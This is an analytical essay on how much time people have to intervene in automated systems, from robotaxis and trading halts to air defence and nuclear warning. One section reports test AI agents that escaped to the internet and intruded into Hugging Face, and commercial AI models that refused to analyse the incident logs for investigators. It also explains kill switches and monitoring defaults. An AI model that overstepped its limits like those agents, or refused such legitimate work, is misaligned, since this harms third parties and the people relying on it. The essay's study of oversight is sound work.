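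A Waymo assistant also starts with less knowledge of the scene than a driver reading in the front seat. Waymo's *Advice, not control* explains that its assistants do not watch the cars continuously and only respond to specific requests. They have to make sense of each scene from scratch, and a quick answer may be wrong. The senator's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. Waymo says its cars can reject advice, but this car did not reject the incorrect information.

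Because the cars waited for approval, everyone could see the overload on the streets. If Waymo had instead given the assistants a veto, with each car crossing after 10 seconds unless an assistant objected, the same backlog would have caused far less congestion. But most cars would have crossed without a human check, and nobody outside the company would have known. The veto might still have been the better design if the assistants almost always confirmed what the cars had planned. Choosing between the two designs requires data on how often an assistant prevented a mistake.

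Waymo has since added a way to mark an area as having a power cut, which gives its cars more context and reduces their need for confirmation. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now also triggers an internal alert. At the hearing in March 2026, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not say how many people it had added. KQED also reported that, from July 2026, a California law requires operators to let emergency workers reach a person by telephone within 30 seconds. To meet that limit in the next blackout, operators will probably need to staff these calls separately from the cars' requests.

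## Gaining time with early warning, pauses, limits and safe defaults

When the time margin is negative, a designer can change the situation, the decider, or both. In the braking example, the driver gained almost a second on a dry road by going a sixth slower. In other systems, designers can gain time by raising the alarm earlier, making the decision before the emergency, or pausing the process while someone decides. If still nobody decides in time, a safe default can limit the harm.

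### An earlier alarm for stroke

Doctors can begin a thrombectomy only after someone has noticed the blocked artery on a scan and assembled the team to remove the clot. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested software that searches the scan for the blockage automatically. On average, it finishes its analysis less than five minutes after the scan and alerts the stroke team by phone. Team members can then view the images and message one another in the same app.

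Four hospitals in the Houston area switched the software on one after another, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. The staggered start helps separate the software's effect from other improvements, because treatment times can be compared with those at hospitals still waiting for it. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the software shortened the time from arrival to the start of the procedure by 11.2 minutes, with a margin of error from 4.2 to 18.2. The median time without the software was 100 minutes.

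The trial can't show how much of the saving came from the alert and how much from the shared messages. Staff also knew that colleagues could see their response times, which may have hurried them.

The evidence that the 11 minutes improved outcomes is much weaker. After 90 days, 42% of patients treated while the software was in use were independent, compared with 32% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. After adjustment, the odds of independence with the software could have been anywhere from less than half to four times the odds without it. The pooled trials described earlier found that an hour's delay left about 52 fewer patients in 1,000 independent, so treating patients 11 minutes sooner should leave about 10 more in 1,000 independent. A trial would need roughly 40,000 patients in each group to detect that difference reliably.

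Deaths fell from 31% to 13%. Saving 11 minutes can't plausibly explain most of that drop, because the pooled trials found no clear effect of delay on deaths. Patients in the later group had fewer blockages in the internal carotid artery and slightly better scans on arrival, and chance may also have contributed. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues could not explain the drop, so hospitals shouldn't expect the same result from using the software.

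Newer studies also report faster treatment, but their designs are weaker. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 84 patients treated at one hospital before it adopted the software with 138 treated afterwards. Other changes at the hospital between 2018 and 2022 could have contributed to the improvement, and at least one author is affiliated with the software's maker. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a review, cites a before-and-after study of 262 patients in which treatment at the main hospital began 15 minutes sooner and transfers from smaller hospitals took 37 minutes less. The Houston trial excluded transferred patients, so it could not have found this reduction in transfer times.

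An early alert saves time only if someone can start work on it. Suppose a specialist needs 10 minutes to confirm a blockage and the treatment team needs 30 minutes to assemble. Treatment starts after 40 minutes if the team waits for the specialist before assembling, but after 30 if the alert summons the team at once. If the team is already assembled and the operating room is in use, the alert saves no time.

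Summoning the team at once also means that false alarms waste the team's time. Suppose 10 in every 100 scanned patients have a blockage, and the software detects 90% of blockages but also raises an alarm for 10% of the other patients. It then produces 9 correct alerts and 9 false ones, so half of the call-outs are unnecessary. A hospital could use the alert only to have a specialist look at the scan immediately. Each false alarm would then take up only a minute or two, but the hospital would lose some of the time gained by summoning the team at once. The Houston trial counted only patients who had the procedure, so it doesn't show how much time false alarms waste.

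### Deciding before the emergency

People can also gain time by making part of the decision in calm conditions. Neerincx and colleagues include prepared routines, such as simple rules, checklists and *plays*, among their six guidelines for teams of people and AI agents. A play, an idea borrowed from sports, is a coordinated set of actions that the team has rehearsed and can start with one short command.

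Suppose a rescue team needs 20 seconds to recognise that a building is about to collapse, 60 seconds to agree who does what, and 10 seconds to start. An "evacuate" play, which assigns roles in advance, removes most of the 60 seconds, but the team must still recognise the danger. If the team has 30 plays to choose from, selecting one may use up much of the time saved.

The guidelines draw on published research and two expert workshops, the second with 21 participants. The paper reports no test of them and lists evaluation methods among the unsolved problems. Some of the advice has separate support. For example, Neerincx and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic command-and-control setting in which adjusting the division of work to the workload made the team more efficient. That experiment does not show that the six guidelines work together, or that a team with prepared plays decides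 better in an emergency its planners did not foresee.

A rule set in advance can preserve human control when people would have too little time to use a veto, as can an operator's advance approval of life-saving actions. Neerincx and colleagues likewise hold that control depends partly on when people decide and how long they have. A hospital committee that spends a month deciding when an infusion pump should stop by itself has far more influence on the outcome than a nurse with three seconds to object.

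A rule decided in advance may not fit the case. If a play suits 95% of the situations in which people use it and does serious harm in the rest, the designer has to compare that harm with the mistakes people would make without a play. A rule should therefore state when to abandon it, in terms that someone can check quickly. An exception such as "unless conditions are unusual" is too vague, because the team would have to hold the discussion that the rule was meant to avoid.

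### The first minutes of a nuclear accident

Nuclear engineers apply the same idea to whole accidents. German safety rules require automatic systems to control the accidents a plant is designed for without needing the operators to act during the first 30 minutes. Sensors trigger the insertion of the control rods and start the emergency cooling while the crew works out what has happened. A US engineering standard sets minimum times that designers must allow before relying on an operator's action.

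The gain is largest when the diagnosis is difficult. Suppose a crew takes a median of 5 minutes to identify a fault and respond, with a log-spread of 0.8. If the plant needs an action within 10 minutes, the crew is too late in 19% of cases. With the 30 minutes that the rule provides, the crew is too late in about 1% of cases, even though it works no faster.

Even when automation handles the first minutes of an emergency, operators can still intervene wrongly. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. The operators cut back the flow less than three minutes later because a misleading water-level reading made them think the system was too full. Part of the reactor core melted. A plant could lock its controls for the first 30 minutes, but then the crew could not step in if the automation failed.

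Operators also lose the 30 minutes if the automatic system fails. The reactor crew in the Human Cognitive Reliability example had only 79 seconds because the automatic shutdown had not worked.

Needless shutdowns are another drawback, since a reactor that stops because of a faulty sensor produces no electricity until the operators restart it. Designers reduce these shutdowns by fitting several sensors and requiring more than one to signal danger before the reactor stops. Suppose each of four sensors gives a false signal in 1% of tests and misses a real danger in 1%. If any one sensor can stop the reactor, it stops needlessly in 3.9% of tests. If at least two must signal danger, that falls to 0.06%, and the system misses only about 4 real dangers in a million.

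A vote among sensors that take readings at the same time adds almost no delay, unlike waiting for more readings from one sensor. However, the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. Four sensors with the same design fault could all miss the danger.

### The flash crash and the five-second pause

A trading exchange can gain time in a way that drivers and doctors cannot, by stopping the process that is doing the harm. On 6 May 2010, in the flash crash, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A large fund had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster as volume rose.

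According to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. By then, buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. CME Group, which runs the exchange, says the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second as traders sold 1,100 contracts. At that rate, the remaining buy orders would have run out in another half second.

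The exchange's computers then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not match them. The gap between the best buying and selling prices had widened to 6.5 points just before the pause. When trading resumed, the gap was back to its usual 0.25 points, and the contract's price went on to rise by more than 40 points.

CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The exchange had an interest in saying so, but slides from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising. The recovery therefore didn't depend on the fund stopping its sales, which fits the explanation that the market lacked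 buyers.

One episode can't show what would have happened without the pause. Prices might have fallen a little further and then attracted buyers anyway. The pause applied only to the futures, and many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, some to a penny.

The right length for a pause depends on who has to use it. Suppose trading programs need half a second to reassess the market, while human traders need a median of 20 seconds, with a log-spread of 0.6. A five-second pause is enough for the programs but for only 1% of the people, while a two-minute pause is enough for almost everyone. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short if a major news event moved the market.

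### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A market-wide safeguard may do little for a single firm whose own program is out of control. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital began using new trading software, but its technicians had not installed it on one of eight servers. Orders sent to that server activated old code that did not track when they had been filled, so it kept buying and selling. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million.

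That averages about $10 million a minute. A halt triggered by the price of one stock gave poor protection because the program spread its trading over so many stocks. A limit on the firm's own holdings would have reacted to the actual fault.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. If those holdings grew steadily, they passed $2 million in about a second. No employee could have acted that quickly, but a computer could have checked the holdings against the limit.

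An early warning adds to the time available only if it reaches someone who understands it. Starting almost 90 minutes before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 emails about an error in the new software. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the trading began, the staff had no procedure ready for disconnecting the whole system. They tried to repair it while it ran, and removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old code then ran on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. Disconnecting all eight servers from the market would have stopped new trades before anyone had diagnosed the fault, although Knight would still have had to sell the shares it held.

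### Today's trading limits and what they cost

Regulators introduced halts for individual stocks soon after the flash crash. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the first version, which stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within the previous five. That version took effect only after trades had occurred at the extreme price. The current version sets a moving band around the recent average price and prevents trades outside it.

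Futures have their own limits. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute pause outside US trading hours. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a shorter pause for sudden price jumps, which typically lasts 2 to 10 seconds according to Topstep's *CME Velocity Logic*, a help page for traders. The table compares the main US limits.

| What it covers | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
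| One futures contract | The price moves too many steps within a very short time | A pause of a few seconds |
| S&P 500 futures outside US hours | The price moves more than 3.5% within an hour | A two-minute pause |
| One large company's shares | Quotes stay at the edge of the band, usually 5% from the five-minute average, for 15 seconds | A five-minute pause |
| All US shares | The S&P 500 falls 7%, or later 13%, below the previous day's close before 3:25 pm | A 15-minute halt |
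| All US shares | The S&P 500 falls 20% | The market closes for the day |

The shortest pauses protect against a brief absence of buyers or a faulty program, while the 15-minute halts give people time to read the news and raise money. The 7% limit stopped the whole market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Prices fell further over those weeks. That doesn't mean the halts failed, because a halt can prevent hasty trades but not a decline caused by bad news.

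A false halt stops people from trading at reasonable prices. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual stocks and funds 1,278 times. Many of the pauses affected funds that hold a basket of shares. When a fund or some of the shares it held were not trading, dealers had less information and found it harder to work out what the fund was worth, even though the pauses gave other traders more time.

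Traders may also trigger a halt by rushing to sell before it locks them in. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market reached the 5% limit within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, it reached the 7% limit in about two minutes. The regulator suspended the system that evening, after four days in operation.

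The Chinese limits were close together, so anyone still holding shares after the pause had good reason to sell immediately. The US limits of 7% and 13% are farther apart. Prices in China might have fallen steeply even without limits, so the episode doesn't prove a magnet effect, but it is a good reason to examine how people behave just before a limit as well as after it.

### AI agents that act faster than staff can follow

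A group of AI agents can also do a great deal before anyone understands what is happening. The number of actions they complete before they stop is

actions = actions per second × (time to detect + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect)

Suppose 100 agents each act once every 10 seconds. If detecting a problem takes 5 minutes, staff take 10 minutes to decide to stop the agents, and the stop itself takes 35 seconds, the agents complete 9,350 actions before they stop. Making the stop instantaneous would prevent only 350 of those actions, while a rule that stops the agents as soon as the monitor detects the problem would prevent 6,000.

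In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in a test. They decide not to stop it. |
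| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes an affected internal system offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | The first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction takes place. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | The last recorded action takes place. |
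| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents again. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the intrusion and begins containment. |

Hugging Face contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the last action came after the security team cut network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not say exactly when the company first noticed the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, says the attack ended two days after detection. If so, most of the harm that a faster response could have prevented occurred in those two days.

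In OpenAI's case, the long delays came before any order to stop. The alert came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents reached the internet and six days after the intrusion ended. The company had also seen signs of trouble in a test on 27 June, although stopping that test alone might not have prevented what followed. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

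Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that agents took over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. An operator who needed 30 seconds to judge each action would have fallen steadily behind even at that average rate, and the agents did most of the work in a single day, so one person could not have checked every action by hand as it happened. The company used AI to analyse the records, and says this took hours instead of the usual days.

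That analysis began with a delay because the commercial AI models that the team tried first refused to process the records. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. To avoid such a delay, Hugging Face recommends having a suitable model tested and ready before an incident. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

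OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only when the instruction arrives. Other parts of a job may keep running, but they can get no more output from the model. The system could have shortened the July incident only if a person or a rule had triggered it much sooner.

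A default can stop a system when nobody gives the order. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a run that OpenAI's monitoring flags now stops unless staff clear the flag within a set time. This reverses the veto window, in which an action proceeds unless someone objects. A team too overloaded to review flags in time will therefore stop some runs needlessly, but it will no longer let dangerous flagged runs continue by accident.

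The monitoring adds 20% to the cost of computing, and needless stops add more. If it examines 1,000 runs a day and wrongly flags 2% of them, staff receive 20 false flags a day. If they clear 80% of these in time, four harmless runs still stop every day. That may be acceptable when researchers can restart a run from a saved copy. But staff who receive so many false flags may begin to clear flags without looking, and clearing a flag carelessly is as dangerous as missing a veto. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how many false alerts have led to a stop.

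Limits can reduce harm even when nobody has detected a problem. A company could let an agent read any number of files but allow it only 20 changes to outside systems before a person reviews them. If a review takes 10 minutes and the agent could make a change every second, the limit reduces the worst case from 600 changes to 20. In ordinary use, it also leaves the agent idle for most of those 10 minutes, so a sensible limit applies mainly to actions that are hard to undo.

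Someone also needs the authority to order a stop. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes a bill in the US Congress that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to halt them. But when a business builds such a model into its own software, a stop could disrupt important services that depend on it, and it may be unclear whether the developer or the business should decide. Settling that question during an incident would use up the time that the switch was meant to save.

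### When stopping is safe

Stopping is a common default because it prevents further action, but it isn't always harmless. It is better than carrying on if

S + s × T < C

where S is the harm done by the act of stopping, s is the harm per minute while the system is stopped, T is the number of minutes until someone can deal with the problem, and C is the expected harm of carrying on in the meantime. Suppose a warehouse robot loses contact with its operator. Stopping does 1 unit of harm, blocking the aisle does 0.5 units a minute, and carrying on would do an expected 10 units. Stopping is better if help arrives within 18 minutes.

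In practice, a designer can apply this test by asking four questions:

1. Can the system reach the stopped state safely from wherever it might be when the decision fails?
2. Will it stay safe there until help arrives?
3. Does anyone depend on it continuing?
4. What happens if every similar system stops at the same time?

An aircraft in flight cannot stop where it is, so its default has to keep it flying, for example by holding its height and direction until a pilot responds or an automatic system lands it. Even on the runway, the pilot can stop safely only up to a certain speed, called V1.

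Switching off is not a safe default for a ventilator, because a patient who cannot breathe without it may suffer brain damage within minutes. If the software cannot determine how to adjust the breathing, continuing at the last safe setting and sounding an alarm is usually better than stopping. The machine can also fail completely, so hospitals keep a hand-operated breathing bag near the bed, which works only if someone trained to use it arrives in time.

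Stopping one part of a system may not make the whole system safe, so the safe default for a nuclear reactor has to include cooling as well as shutdown. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, initially at about 6% of full power. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then cut the power to their cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

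The fourth question matters for fleets. One stationary robotaxi may be a minor obstacle, but the cars that waited for answers in San Francisco blocked traffic together. A designer who tests a single car would underestimate s, the harm per minute. Companies that use the same AI model for hospital appointments, deliveries and customer service could face a similar problem if its supplier stopped it everywhere at once. They would need a slower manual procedure and enough staff who still know how to use it.

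A system also has to detect that nobody is deciding before it can apply a safe default. Some trains brake when the driver releases a handle or pedal. In 2003, a driver near Waterfall, Australia, had a heart attack, but the weight of his legs kept the pedal down. The train took a curve too fast and derailed, killing seven people. A system that requires the driver to press a button at intervals can detect when a driver is unconscious, because the driver won't respond. But it also interrupts healthy drivers many times a day and stops the train unnecessarily when they respond too slowly.

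## Air defence and nuclear warning, where an opponent sets the pace

An attacker, unlike a crate on the road, responds to what the defender does and usually benefits if the defender runs out of time. Air defence crews and the officers who watch for nuclear missiles therefore have to estimate a deadline that the attacker is trying to bring forward.

### How an opponent shortens the time

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile at 25 km, and shooting it down takes 20 seconds. A missile flying at 300 m/s arrives after 83 seconds, which leaves the crew 63 seconds to decide. At 900 m/s it arrives after 28 seconds and leaves them 8 seconds. An attacker can also make the missile fly lower, so that the radar detects it later.

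The crew may not know which missile it faces, so its deadline is uncertain. If the two types are equally likely, a crew that waits 30 seconds to be sure will be too late half the time. An attacker can also send many missiles at once, which is called a saturation attack, and the crew must then judge them one at a time. At 10 seconds per missile, the crew can judge only six of the slower ones before its 63 seconds run out.

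Deception makes evidence less useful. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Suppose 95% of airliners send a civilian code. If 1% of attackers also send one, receiving the code multiplies the odds that the aircraft is an airliner by 95. If half of attackers send one as a disguise, it multiplies the odds by only 1.9. Engineers can use peacetime tests to measure how often a sensor fails, but the rate of deception may change once an opponent learns what the defender checks.

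### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was pursuing Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) recounts that the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team could compare the crew's memories with data recorded by Aegis, the ship's system of radar, computers and displays. The times below are approximate.

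| Local time | What the aircraft did | What happened on the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Took off and began to climb, sending a civilian code | The radar detected it about 47 nautical miles away |
| 10:18–10:20 | Climbed along a civilian air corridor | An operator checked a list of scheduled flights but did not find a match; the flight was 27 minutes late. Crew members reported a military code associated with F-14s. The ship began sending radio warnings. |
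| 10:21–10:22 | Continued to climb and did not answer | Captain Will Rogers planned to fire if it came within 20 nautical miles |
| 10:23 | Continued to climb | Crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up |
| 10:24 | Came within about 10 nautical miles | Rogers ordered the crew to fire two missiles |

Rogers had a little under four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time, the machine's data were largely right, but the spoken reports were wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* cites Fogarty's figures, which show the aircraft climbing at 400 to 475 mph. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first announced that it was diving at more than 500 mph.

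The crew had time to check the altitude again, which would have taken seconds. But the ship's large screens showed the aircraft's position without its altitude. An operator had to read the altitude from a smaller display and compare successive numbers to see whether the aircraft was climbing. An arrow pointing up or down would have made that comparison unnecessary.

Other checks were less useful than they seemed. Most of the radio warnings went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive, so the aircraft's silence was weak evidence of hostility. The military code may have come from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that both civilian and military aircraft used. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew of another US ship, the Sides, judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes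 fired.

Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited roughly another minute and a half. Waiting longer helps only if the new evidence is accurate, and the reports he heard in that time made the aircraft seem more dangerous.

The inquiry mainly blamed the crew's handling of the data. Fogarty thought stress and a fixed expectation of attack had led people to distort what they read. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet* reports that one officer was at fault for passing information to the captain without adequately verifying it, although the Defense Secretary had the officer's censure withdrawn. The inquiry also blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly near a battle. The US military was investigating itself, and a finding of human error protected an expensive system from criticism. Designers who leave the trend off a display make it more likely that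 an operator under fire will misread a number.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defence system misidentified allied aircraft, and the crews had little independent information with which to catch the error. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown, on the night of 22–23 March. It does not time each step, but the sequence is clear:

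1. A Tornado returning from Iraq began to descend towards its base in Kuwait.
2. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, coming directly towards them.
3. The system sent the aircraft an encrypted identification query and received no reply.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and fired in self-defence.
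5. At 02:48 local time, the missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew members.

The battery's crew had a minute to think but received almost no new information in that time. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. A simpler, unencrypted code could have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

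The board of inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules. It named eight contributing factors, including the rules themselves, the training, the missing codes, a fault on the aircraft and its planned route. Engineers had programmed the Patriot with broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, based on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The board also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew could not know this, and their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system.

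On 2 April a Patriot missile killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, in an F/A-18. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. By later accounts, a commander ordered the crew to ready the launchers, and because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired without a separate order. In the Tornado case people had approved the launch itself, but the same kind of false identification led to both shootdowns.

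The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine data from different sensors. Combining the data is the most important fix when time is short, because an operator who sees only the computer's symbol has no basis for overruling it, even with the authority to do so.

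Training made the operators' task harder. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, while some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had declined.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the two shootdowns at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which corresponds to 2 out of 11. But such errors were rare relative to the number of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the invasion, so one fatal misidentification per 20,000 sorties would lead to about two shootdowns. As in the earlier comparison of warning and braking, a low false-alarm rate is not enough when real threats are rare and a false action kills someone.

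### Time-critical defence in US policy

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, has a special rule for attacks that leave people too little time to respond. The directive also requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without further human action, before development and again before use.

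The directive exempts some defensive systems from this review. They may select and attack objects, such as incoming missiles, to protect a staffed base or crewed vehicle from "time-critical or saturation attacks". An operator must supervise them and be able to stop them before they do unacceptable damage. The systems must still be tested and used in line with the laws of war.

Supervising an air-defence system that fires automatically gives the operator less control than a veto over each shot. If an incoming missile leaves 8 seconds to respond and the operator needs 12 to recognise a mistake, the operator can stop the next shot but not the first. The operator's main decision is therefore when to switch the system on, which depends on knowing which aircraft are likely to enter the area.

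The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the directive was last updated in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new version should cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. This would matter for the time-critical exemption, because speed is a weaker reason for leaving people out of the decision when a force is using software to plan its own strike. That force can often wait, whereas a ship under attack cannot choose when the missile arrives.

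US doctrine is nevertheless moving towards faster attacks. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting guidance approved in April 2026 envisages systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor it. The guidance suggests that the speed of war and rivals' AI may make fully autonomous systems necessary. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

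In a 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued for tighter limits on autonomous weapons. It reasoned that the laws of war require people to judge whether a target is military, whether an attack would harm civilians excessively, and whether to cancel it if circumstances change. Those judgements depend on the particular time and place, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the targets, area, duration and scale of use, with enough supervision for a person to intervene in time.

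These limits allow people to make some of the judgement in advance. An operator can foresee most of what a missile defence might hit if it is active for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, but much less if it runs for a week beneath an airline route. A defender could object that an opponent will attack outside the approved area or period, which is a drawback of the ICRC's proposal. The Vincennes incident also shows that several minutes of human control do not guarantee sound judgement. The control that the ICRC wants requires reliable information as well as time.

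### Minutes to decide on nuclear war

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine may take 10 to 15. Leaders have only part of that time to decide how to respond. Suppose detecting and checking the launch takes 6 minutes, reaching and briefing the president takes 5, and transmitting and carrying out an order takes 7. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the president has 12 minutes to decide. If it takes 12, the last moment to give an order passes 6 minutes before the briefing ends. Published estimates of the decision time are often around 10 minutes, and Ronald Reagan wrote of having six.

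This deadline applies to launching land-based missiles before an attack destroys them. Submarines at sea would probably survive and could retaliate later. A president who gives up the option of launching on warning can wait to see whether the warning was real. Leaders may still feel rushed if they fear that an attack would kill them or cut their communications.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, had minutes to report to his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would probably involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting from high clouds.

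A calculation shows why doubt was reasonable. Suppose the satellites detect 99% of real attacks and raise a false alarm on one night a year, and the chance of a surprise attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000. Only about 1 in 280 alarms would then be real. If leaders in a crisis put the nightly chance at 1 in 1,000, they would give the same alarm a 27% chance of being real. Each side's preparations can therefore make the other more likely to believe a false alarm. In September 1983, relations were very tense because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

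Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts often say he did. He could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have rejected the warning even if he had passed it on as real. Much of the story also comes from his later interviews. Even so, a system that sent its warning straight to the missile forces would have bypassed a person who knew why the warning might be wrong.

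In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, a US defence law made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The Biden-Xi statement sets no minimum time for the decision, so a leader who approved a launch after 30 seconds, on the basis of an AI system's assessment, would formally satisfy it.

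### Does AI give leaders more time?

The argument that AI could give leaders longer to think has four premises:

1. Before a leader can decide, staff must detect the attack, check the evidence and prepare options.
2. AI can do some of this work faster or detect an attack earlier.
3. The attack still takes as long to arrive as it did before.
4. The leader gets the minutes saved and does not have to use them to act sooner.

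If all four premises are true, the leader has more time. Sceptics reply that rivals will use AI to speed up attacks, which undermines the premise that the attack takes as long as before. They also doubt that armed forces will leave the saved minutes unused.

Suppose two rivals each expect 12 minutes of warning and need 6 to prepare a decision. AI cuts preparation to 2 minutes, but the same technology helps each side plan attacks that give the other 5 minutes less warning. The table shows how many minutes one side's leaders would have left to decide.

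| | Rival has no AI | Rival has AI |
|---|---|---|
| Own side has no AI | 6 | 1 |
| Own side has AI | 10 | 5 |

Each side gains 4 minutes by adopting AI, whatever the other does, but if both adopt it, each has 5 minutes instead of 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side makes the choice that is best for itself and both end up worse off. The result depends on the size of the two effects. If faster planning reduced the warning by only 2 minutes, leaders on both sides would have 8 minutes and would be better off with AI.

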